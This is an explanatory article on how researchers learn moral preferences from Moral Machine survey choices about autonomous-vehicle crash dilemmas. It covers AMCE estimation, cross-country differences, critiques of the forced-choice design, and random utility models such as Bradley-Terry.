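# Learning moral preferences from crowd-sourced choices in autonomous vehicle dilemmas

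## Background: the dilemmas, the survey and the missing reward

An autonomous vehicle is a car that drives itself, so its makers have to decide in advance how it should behave in situations that a human driver handles by reflex. The most discussed is an unavoidable crash that will kill one group of people or another. One proposal is to ask the public. Researchers show many people two possible outcomes of such a crash, record which one each person prefers, and fit a statistical model to the answers. The model can then assign a value to any outcome, even one that nobody has judged, and a vehicle could in principle choose the outcome with the highest value. Much of this work uses answers from a single website, the Moral Machine, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners opened in 2016.

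### From the tram to the car

The dilemmas descend from a thought experiment in moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and ordering their execution. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people would let the driver steer toward the one workman and are appalled by the judge. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone either way and so should do the least injury, whereas the judge would injure someone to aid others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to give aid.

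Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, supposed that the vehicle's brakes had failed and then gave the decision to a bystander near the switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, so Foot's reasoning seems to forbid throwing the switch. Thomson thought the bystander is still permitted to throw it, which left the original puzzle open.

Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays, that the trolley problem, strictly speaking, asks why people judge two cases differently when the harms are equal. Many people use the name more loosely for any single tragic choice, and discussions of autonomous vehicles adopted this looser sense. For example, MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* presented the Moral Machine's dilemmas as versions of the trolley problem.

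In the car version, the brakes fail suddenly. The vehicle can stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that can hit a wall, killing its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill a male athlete and a dog who are crossing the street on a red light. Unlike Foot's workmen, who were anonymous and differed only in number, these victims have ages, sexes and occupations, some are riding in the car, and some are breaking the law. The car version leaves out Foot's judge, and every dilemma offers the same kind of act, steering or not steering. People's answers can therefore show which outcomes they prefer, but not why they accept an outcome that comes about in one way and reject it when it comes about in another.

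### The Moral Machine

The website went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a paper in the journal *Science* on the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles, and it crashed under the traffic within half an hour. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they and their colleagues had modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. This worked better than they expected, and visitors came in waves from Reddit's front page and the fan bases of popular video streamers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39.61 million decisions, made in ten languages by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

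A visitor sees two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course and the other what happens if it swerves, with a skull for each character who dies. A button opens a written description. A session has thirteen of these dilemmas, and visitors may play as many sessions as they like or leave partway through. The site randomizes which outcome appears on the left, and plays a short animation after each answer to let the visitor clear their mind.

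After the thirteenth dilemma, the site shows visitors a summary of which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how much each factor mattered to them compared with other visitors. Either before or after this summary, again at random, the site offers an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, religion and politics. The team added the survey about four months after launch, and 492,921 people filled it in.

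Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other. The twenty possible characters are a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and an elderly woman, a large man and a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The experiment varies nine factors. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether a group dies when the car stays or when it swerves, whether the group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

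Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in a session each focus on one character factor, with two dilemmas per factor. The supplement by Awad and colleagues describes how the program builds them. For an age dilemma, it picks a group size from one to five and draws that many pairs, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex, such as a boy and a man or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger characters form one group and the older characters the other. Gender dilemmas match each character with its counterpart of the other sex, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. Fitness dilemmas use large people, ordinary adults and athletes, and species dilemmas match a pet with any human. For a number dilemma, the program places identical characters on both sides and adds extra ones to one side. It draws the extras from the whole cast, so they sometimes include cats.

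Social status was less clear-cut than the other factors. The program used three tiers, with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom, the ordinary man and woman in the middle, and the pregnant woman, the executives and the doctors at the top. For their main analysis, Awad and colleagues kept only the contrast between homeless people and executives, which is easier to interpret. They state that the tiers reflect common perceptions of these characters, and that they themselves do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

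The program then randomises the three situational factors in each dilemma, within limits that keep the scene plausible. One outcome always requires staying on course and the other requires swerving. The choice is never between two groups of passengers, because that would require a second car. Legality applies only to pedestrians, since only they can cross illegally. The program can generate roughly 26 million dilemmas, spread very unevenly across types. Before the situational factors are added, it can compose 1,168,629 different dilemmas about number but only 461 about age, though each session includes two dilemmas of each type.

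The remaining dilemma of the thirteen is random. The program fills both sides with any characters in any number, so three executives and a dog might face one girl. These dilemmas are more informative than their small share suggests, because age dilemmas always have equal numbers on the two sides and so cannot show directly how many elderly people a respondent would sacrifice for one child. A fitted model will produce such an exchange rate anyway, but without the random dilemmas it would rest on assumption alone.

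Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and cling on. The Moral Machine assumes that every character in the chosen path will die and that the car can identify doctors and criminals without error. Awad and colleagues concede that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project tractable.

The purpose of the data is less settled. Awad and Dsouza write that they wanted to start a public conversation about what people expect of autonomous vehicles, and were not prescribing that the answers be used to train real ones. But both also belong to Noothigattu's team, which started from the premise that the same data could be used to automate decisions as well as to understand people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another use of the survey's design, in which language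 models, the systems behind chatbots, judged 10,000 dilemmas that varied the same nine factors.

### A score, a correct action or a bare choice

Awad and colleagues illustrate the site with a dilemma in which two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing against the signal. They will die if the car stays on course. If it swerves, its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy, will die. A researcher who wants a machine to learn from this dilemma can attach quite different kinds of data to it.

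A designer can give each outcome a score, which in machine learning is called a reward. A machine trained on rewards learns to act in ways that earn the highest total. Whoever writes the reward has to settle the moral question beforehand. If the designer deducts one point per death, both outcomes score minus three, and the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which built 200 collision scenarios for a software driver, uses a penalty that grows with the number of pedestrians hit. By that measure, staying on course is clearly the worse outcome here, because passengers are not counted.

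Another kind of data labels the correct action but includes no number. Mbrice and colleagues derived two sets of such labels from a written codebook, one for each of two ethical theories. Their utilitarian rule is to choose the action that kills the fewest pedestrians, which in the dilemma above means swerving, while the Kantian rule is always to stay on course. The same dilemma therefore has two opposite "correct" answers, and a machine trained on either set of labels learns what the codebook's writers had already decided.

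The Moral Machine supplies choices, without scores or correct actions. The guide to *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), a dataset in the same format as the original, reproduces one complete record. Each dilemma has two rows, one per outcome. The columns give the number of each of the twenty characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, the colour of any crossing signal, and whether they die if the car stays or if it swerves. A column headed "Saved" contains a 1 in one row and a 0 in the other. In the example, a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat are in the car, and the same four characters plus a male athlete are crossing legally. The respondent saved the passengers. None of the 41 columns records how much better that outcome seemed to the respondent, or why.

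Researchers therefore learn moral preferences "without explicit reward labels". The recorded choices also omit how strongly respondents feel and why they chose as they did. The site has no button for indifference, so a firm conviction and a coin toss are recorded the same way. Someone who keeps the car on course in the dilemma with the three elderly pedestrians may want to save the boy, may think that people who cross on red should bear the risk, may believe that a car should protect its passengers, or may hold that a car should never change direction. All four motives produce the same click. Researchers can distinguish them only by comparing choices across several dilemmas, such as ones in which the boy is on the crossing or the elderly people have a green light.

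Awad and colleagues based their experiment on conjoint analysis, a survey method in which respondents either choose between options or rate each one, and they asked respondents to choose. The optional survey also had sliders for stating how much each of the nine factors mattered, but the team left those answers out of its article. Ratings would not have supplied a true reward either, because they would still have been opinions, expressed as numbers. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the lack of any agreed ethical principles the main obstacle to automating such decisions, and they turn to people's choices because philosophers have argued over the principles for centuries without settling them.

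### Features, utility and preference vectors

Before a computer can learn from a choice, someone has to describe the two outcomes in a form it can compare. A feature is a measured property of an outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues use 22 features: whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, its legal position, and a count for each of the twenty characters. They then add the total number of characters as a 23rd. If each outcome is described by the people who survive it, the dilemma with the three elderly pedestrians becomes two lists of feature values.

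| Feature | Car swerves: pedestrians survive | Car stays: passengers survive |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly men | 2 | 0 |
| Elderly women | 1 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 1 |
| Women | 0 | 1 |
| Boys | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other 15 characters | 0 | 0 |
| Total characters | 3 | 3 |
| Position | On the crossing | In the car |
| Legality | Crossing illegally | Does not apply |

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses a different list. It starts from the same dilemma but translates the characters into broader traits, so the two elderly men and the elderly woman count as three under "old". Choosing a list involves a moral assumption, because a model can only represent respondents as caring about things that are on it.

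To explain why a respondent chose one list over the other, researchers assume that each outcome has a utility for that person, meaning a value that can't be observed directly. Utility here doesn't mean happiness or imply utilitarian ethics, so a respondent who always spares the law-abiding, however many others die, has utilities too. In the simplest models, utility is calculated from weights, one for each feature, which express how much one more surviving boy or one more surviving jaywalker raises or lowers the value of an outcome. The full list of a person's weights is that person's preference vector. Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles", though they are only the numbers that best fit a dozen choices. Utilities and rewards both rank outcomes, but a designer gives the machine its reward, whereas researchers estimate utilities from people's choices.

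Noothigattu and colleagues turn these guesses into a machine's decision in four steps. They collect respondents' choices between pairs of outcomes, learn a model of each respondent's preferences from those choices, and merge the individual models into one model of the group. When a vehicle faces a dilemma, it applies a voting rule to the merged model to select an outcome. It does this only after every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed, and only if the law doesn't determine what it should do.

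## What people chose on average, and how far the question shaped the answers

A single choice between two outcomes doesn't show which difference between them mattered, so Awad and colleagues averaged over millions of choices to separate the effects of nine factors. Researchers still use these averages as a standard for human preferences. When later experiments asked similar questions in other ways, people's answers were much the same on some of the factors and very different on others.

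### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues measured each factor by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute of the group changes and the other attributes vary as they did in the experiment. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σ w(c) × [P(young, c) − P(old, c)]

Here c is one combination of all the other attributes in the dilemma, such as who is in the car and who has a green light. P(young, c) is the share of respondents who spare a younger group under c, and P(old, c) is the share who spare an older group under c. The weight w(c) sets how much c counts in the average, and the weights add up to 1.

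As an invented example, suppose that a boy always faces an elderly man and only the crossing signals vary. With no signals, 80% of respondents spare the boy. If the boy has a green light and the man a red one, 90% spare the boy, and if the lights are reversed, only 40% do. Comparing how often the boy and the man are spared when each is in the same legal position isolates the effect of age.

| Legal position | Spare the boy | Spare the elderly man | Difference |
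|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Crossing on green, the other on red | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Crossing on red, the other on green | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |

If the three rows count equally, the AMCE is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.40. If four in five dilemmas have no signals and the other two rows each get a tenth of the weight, the AMCE is 0.54, even though respondents' preferences are the same. The Moral Machine did show dilemmas without signals more often than the others. Awad and colleagues corrected for this by giving the three legal positions equal weight, which makes the factors easier to compare but does not make the mix of dilemmas resemble real roads.

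The subtraction is informative because a program assigned the circumstances at random. If the site had mostly given children green lights and elderly people red ones, a preference for law-abiding pedestrians would have looked like a preference for the young. With random assignment, younger and older groups face the same range of circumstances, so any consistent difference in how often people spare them comes from age. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of age without a theory of how people weigh age against legality. Awad and colleagues regressed whether the respondent spared the group, coded as yes or no, on the attribute being studied.

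Since passengers can't jaywalk, the team compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals. They compared legal with illegal crossing only when both groups were on foot. They also had to assume that earlier dilemmas don't influence later answers and that it doesn't matter which outcome appears on the left. When they recalculated the effects for each of the thirteen positions in a session and for each side of the screen, the differences were small and no effect changed direction.

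An AMCE also depends on which groups the dilemmas compare. At first, for instance, the gender dilemmas only compared women with men. The site later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but the main analysis left them out. A choice between two groups of women can't show a preference for women over men. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, increase those of the three situational factors, and leave the effect of number unchanged. The ranking of the nine factors therefore depends partly on the site's design, which also affects later work that uses the figures. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, for example, scores each language model by the distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones, and that distance means little unless the model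 and the humans faced a similar mix of dilemmas.

An AMCE also cannot predict what a particular person will choose. Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49 for age. Because one of the two groups always survives, the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older group add up to 1, so 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group in about three dilemmas out of four. That average could arise if three quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. It could also arise if everyone spared the young most of the time but made exceptions when, for example, the young were crossing on red.

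### Strong and weak preferences

The largest effect was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues say these three preferences could be building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers have to consider. The next strongest preferences were for pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't, and for executives over homeless people. The preferences for fit people over large ones and for women over men were weaker still. Respondents slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for staying on course, so respondents chose it in about 53 out of 100 dilemmas.

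The researchers also ranked the individual characters. They used only random dilemmas with a single character on one side, and compared how often respondents spared that character with how often they spared an ordinary man or woman. The baby in the stroller ranked highest, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and then the doctors, athletes and executives. The large woman and man, the homeless person, the elderly man and woman, the dog, the criminal and the cat ranked below the ordinary adults. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an ordinary adult, and the probability of sparing a cat was 0.16 lower. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.49 for age, because a lone character in a random dilemma can face between one and five characters on the other side.

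Sparing humans over pets is the strongest of the nine preferences, but it is an average over all the human characters. Respondents evidently made an exception for the criminal, who ranked below the dog.

### Respondents and countries

Awad and colleagues tested whether these preferences varied with personal characteristics among respondents who had completed the optional survey. For each of the nine factors, they ran one regression that included all six characteristics from the survey, so that an effect of age, for instance, would not be mistaken for an effect of gender. No characteristic shifted any preference by as much as 0.1. The largest effects involved gender and religion. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06, and a rise of one standard deviation in religiosity went with an increase of 0.09 in the inclination to spare humans. In an author's manuscript,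 Awad and colleagues also report that more religious respondents were less inclined to spare the lawful (by 0.08) and the fit (by 0.06). The published article prints a percent sign after some of these numbers, but they appear to be on the same 0-to-1 scale as the AMCEs, so 0.06 would mean six percentage points.

The team also split respondents into opposing groups, such as the most and least religious quarters, or people earning under $10,000 and over $80,000 a year. None of the nine average preferences reversed in any group. For example, both men and women preferred on average to spare women. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is theoretically important but not essential for policymakers. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compares the averages of large groups, and two groups can have the same average while the people within each disagree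 sharply.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and standardized them so that each factor had the same spread. They then grouped the countries into three large clusters, using an algorithm that started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the groups whose members were most alike. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and a number of territories with French influence.

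The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. The clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured law-abiding people over jaywalkers, or pedestrians over passengers.

These comparisons are easy to misread because they are relative. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which adapts the dilemmas to robots run by language models, uses scores from the Moral Machine's public results page. These scores range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference on each factor to 1 for the country with the strongest.

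| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means only that no other ranked country had a weaker preference for sparing more lives, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths. In the plots by Awad and colleagues, the national AMCEs for this preference run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even at the low end respondents spared the larger group in about 70% of the relevant dilemmas.

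Some of the variation between countries correlates with other national statistics. Respondents in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing more people, and those in collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for sparing the young. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Where incomes are more unequal, respondents favoured executives over homeless people more strongly, and where women's health and survival are better, they favoured women more strongly. The correlations are moderate, between 0.29 and 0.50. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what causes them, but take them as a sign that the data reflect real differences between societies. This is reasonable, since careless clicking would be unlikely to correlate with income inequality.

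The clusters are rougher than their names imply. Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with nine cultural regions on a widely used map of world values. Only about 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their group, though this was far better than chance.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's participants were people who had heard about the site and chose to visit it, not a drawn sample. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest treating them as representative of internet users interested in the technology, who are also the most likely early buyers of autonomous vehicles. The participants' answers may be useful to a manufacturer but are less useful to a government, because elderly people who never visited the site will also cross roads used by these vehicles.

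The team tested how much the unrepresentative sample affected the results for the United States. They sorted the American respondents and a census sample into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and gave extra weight to respondents from cells that were under-represented on the Moral Machine site. Twenty cells contained no Moral Machine respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the census sample. The reweighting barely changed the five strongest effects. Only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably.

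Reweighting assumes that participants think like non-participants of the same age, gender, income and education. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and they did not reweight the answers from the other 129 countries. The worldwide averages also depend on how many people happened to visit from each country, and the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France are all over-represented. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting countries by population would give India and China a large influence. The researchers consider each option both justifiable and open to criticism, and they left the worldwide sample unweighted.

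A separate experiment gives better evidence that self-selection did not produce the main results, at least in the United States and Britain. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, recruited samples in both countries that roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. When participants had to choose between two groups, as in the Moral Machine, their choices closely matched the global pattern, but the pattern changed when the researchers altered the question.

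### A third option

Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine doesn't let respondents say that a car should ignore a difference. Someone who thinks age should be irrelevant must still choose to kill either the young or the old. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 2,352 people to two versions of a questionnaire. Both versions asked how autonomous vehicles should act on eight factors, one at a time, leaving out pets. One version offered two answers, for example to kill children and save elderly people or to kill elderly people and save children. The other added a third answer, in this case to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

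When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. With that third option available, 77.3% chose equal treatment for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

The 87.7% is compatible with the weak preference for women on the Moral Machine. When two options differ only in the sex of the victims, even a very slight preference is enough to decide the answer. On the Moral Machine, the signals and the positions of the groups vary too, so other factors often outweigh a slight preference. A forced choice about a single factor therefore shows which way people lean but not how strongly.

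People might have picked equal treatment because it was the only option that did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second experiment with 843 Americans. The third option now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was legality, where 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law. In a third experiment, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car has to swerve, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could not accept some of the second car's additional features and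 reject others. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but strongly objected to favoring executives had to reject both.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues accept that respondents to the Moral Machine could not directly state a preference for equality. But respondents could express one indirectly, because each dilemma involves at least two moral factors. Someone who thinks that a car should ignore age can decide by the signals instead. If millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list. Awad and colleagues also point out that "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds much nicer than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. The new wording in the second experiment reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

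People who ignore age spare the younger group about half the time, so they contribute nothing to its AMCE, while people who always spare the young contribute 1, the maximum. The average therefore could not be 0.49 if more than 51% of the choices came from people who ignored age. In Bigman and Gray's survey, 77.3% said that cars should treat young and old equally. Unless the Moral Machine's visitors were very unlike the people surveyed, some of that 77.3% would have let age influence them when they had to choose. Neither answer is obviously mistaken, because a person may feel drawn to save a child and still not want that feeling built into every car.

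In their reply, Awad and colleagues also used the slider settings that they had left out of their original article. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common setting for inaction, pedestrians over passengers, fitness and gender, where preferences had also been weak in the dilemmas. It was not the most common setting for species, number, age or legality. The two methods disagreed only on status. Respondents had favoured executives in the dilemmas, but mostly asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed an implicit bias that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

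The sliders are a less independent test than they appear, because each started at a rough estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but a small adjustment from a biased starting point is not a fresh answer. The starting positions would have made the slider settings match the choices more closely, which makes the disagreement over status more convincing.

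### Status, gender, legality and age

If a car has to hit either a woman ahead or a man in the other lane, "equal treatment" doesn't determine which one it should hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that victims' personal characteristics don't influence the decision. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons for the choice, so the car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

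They offered 102 people each of these rules as a third option in dilemmas between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Every option stated who would die, which addresses the earlier complaint about wording. Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% of the time for status, but only 41% of the time for age. In the rest of the age dilemmas, they wanted the car to save the child. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67%, and alternation 61%.

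The sample is small, and the researchers warn against comparing their figures directly with earlier ones. Still, the difference between age and the other two characteristics is large, and it appears within the same group of people. It also fits the earlier experiments, in which the preference for high status disappears in every format that lets people reject it, and the preferences for women and for fit people are so weak that they are mostly tie-breakers. The preference for the young is the only one of this kind that a substantial share of people keep when they have an alternative. That share ranges from about a quarter to more than half, depending on how the alternative is worded.

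Staying on course was surprisingly popular, given that it had the smallest AMCE of all. People apparently attach little value to inaction when it competes with other considerations, but find it the least objectionable way to settle a case once they have decided to ignore who the victims are. Paulo and colleagues think this is because inaction doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. They similarly interpret an earlier experiment by De Freitas and Cikara, in which people were more outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group than by cars that kill at random, even when people didn't favour that group. On this reading, people value randomness for its impartiality.

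The evidence that people prefer to spare those who cross legally is more mixed. Equal treatment was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first experiment, but a small majority favoured the law-abiding in their second, and people who answered with sliders clearly favoured them. One reason may be that crossing on red is an action, unlike age or gender. Paulo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may reject impartiality when someone is responsible for causing the dilemma.

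Responsibility also seems to matter more when the scene looks more real. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed 103 students black-and-white line drawings of traffic scenes and another 101 students three-dimensional animations of the same scenes. The students rated how relevant each of ten considerations was to the car's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than choosing who should live. In scenes with a high risk of harm, the average rating for a pedestrian's moral responsibility was 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. In low-risk scenes, students who saw the animations rated damage to the car lower and physical harm higher than those who saw the drawings. Students gave social status an average rating below 2 in both formats.

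Gros and colleagues interpret these differences as a shift toward utilitarianism. That fits the lower concern for the car but not the greater attention to who was to blame. The experiment can't show what caused the shift, because the two groups took part about a year apart and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and movement. The results still suggest that answers collected with static drawings, like those on the Moral Machine site, may understate how much people care about fault.

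### The number of lives

When Bigman and Gray added an equal-treatment option, saving more people was the only one of the eight preferences they tested that remained the most common answer. That preference also held in a more realistic setting. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a car in virtual reality and steer into one of two lanes with different obstacles ahead. Most spared the larger number of people, and the other variables had only a limited influence.

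The preference also appears when nobody is certain to die. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment in which people decided how far an autonomous vehicle should keep from the vehicles on its left and right. The middle of the lane gave the lowest total risk of an accident. People chose the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people, but otherwise moved the car toward the one with fewer. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash so that there would be fewer victims if one happened. This task is much closer to what a real car has to do than the Moral Machine's dilemmas are.

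*Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026), however, reports three experiments in which an autonomous vehicle could save either one life or many. The experiments found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians an equal chance of survival, even when participants were offered other probabilities. If one passenger faces ten pedestrians, always sacrificing the passenger kills one person, while a coin toss kills five and a half on average. People who support the coin toss accept the additional expected deaths for the sake of fairness.

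A forced choice can't detect a preference for a coin toss, because the respondent has to pick a side. The data then record a stronger preference for the larger or smaller group than the person actually holds. Bigman and Gray's third option does not fully capture this view either, because "treat equally" can mean giving each group the same chance or giving each person the same weight, and these lead to different policies in a choice between one and ten. The preference for saving more lives is still the best supported of the Moral Machine's findings about human victims, but it remains unsettled how firmly people hold it when a lottery is available.

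The preference for humans over pets has been tested less. Bigman and Gray left it out, and Paulo and colleagues asked only about people. The slider responses confirmed the preference, and it was positive on average in every demographic group, so there is little reason to doubt its direction. Its strength is less certain because the effect was weaker in the Southern cluster.

### Approving of a car and buying one

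Participants in all of these experiments judged what a car should do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) also asked people what they would buy. The Moral Machine's designers launched the site to accompany this work. Between June and November 2015, the three researchers ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

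In the first survey, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), the median answer for how cars should be programmed was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives at stake. Moral Machine respondents, by contrast, slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. That preference was among the smallest of the nine measured, and the only one that changed noticeably when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American sample, so it is probably the least dependable of their results.

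People still approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives when they imagined themselves and a family member inside, but they were reluctant to buy one. In the third survey, the median likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and their relative to minimize casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car participants would buy themselves.

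Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimized casualties, but each buyer has a reason to choose one that doesn't. Regulation is the usual remedy, so the last two surveys asked about it. Participants mostly opposed laws that would require cars to sacrifice their passengers. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that a rule meant to save lives could increase deaths overall if it delays the adoption of cars that are safer in every other respect.

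These answers date from a time when almost nobody had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, and the researchers warned that the attitudes might not last. What people say about buying a hypothetical car is also a poor guide to what they actually buy. But the gap between approval and purchase doesn't depend on small differences in wording, since it appeared in ratings, in a division of points and in answers to a direct question about regulation. The gap also matters for interpreting the Moral Machine, where respondents decide for a car they are not riding in. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, people were most willing to sacrifice passengers when the car was somebody else's.

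## How choices are turned into a utility function

Averages over millions of choices show how much age or legality matters across many dilemmas, but a vehicle in a crash has to compare two particular outcomes. Researchers make this comparison possible with a utility function, a formula that turns the features of any outcome into a number. They choose the form of the formula and estimate its weights from people's choices.

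### Scoring an outcome

Write an outcome as a list of feature values, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and a respondent's preference vector as w = (w₁, w₂, …). In the simplest model, the utility of the outcome is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A hypothetical respondent assigns 0.9 to each child spared, 0.5 to each adult and 0.2 to each elderly person, and subtracts 0.3 if the car swerves. The car can swerve and spare a child and an adult, or stay on course and spare three elderly people.

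| Feature | Weight | Car swerves | Car stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children spared | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Adults spared | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Elderly people spared | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Swerving | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Utility** | | **1.1** | **0.6** |

Swerving has the higher utility, by 0.5. In this formula the third elderly person adds exactly as much as the first, and a child counts the same whoever else is on the crossing. Real answers differ from this simple addition in some respects, but a weighted sum doesn't have to use simple counts. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, point out that only the weights have to enter linearly, while the features can be any fixed function of the raw description. A researcher who suspects that each additional death matters less than the one before can define separate features for the first, second and third elderly person and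 give each its own weight.

### Adding noise

The formula on its own implies that this respondent would swerve every time. Real people are less consistent. As Li and Xu note, they sometimes give different answers to the same question, or choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No single utility function can reproduce such answers exactly. Random utility models get around this by adding a random amount ε, the noise, to the utility of each outcome. The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher total, so the probability of choosing a over b is:

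P(a over b) = P(ε_b − ε_a < u(a) − u(b)) = F(u(a) − u(b))

F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. The probability depends on the two utilities only through their difference, d = u(a) − u(b).

The shape of F depends on what kind of noise the researcher assumes. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

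P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With normally distributed noise, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

P(a over b) = Φ(d)

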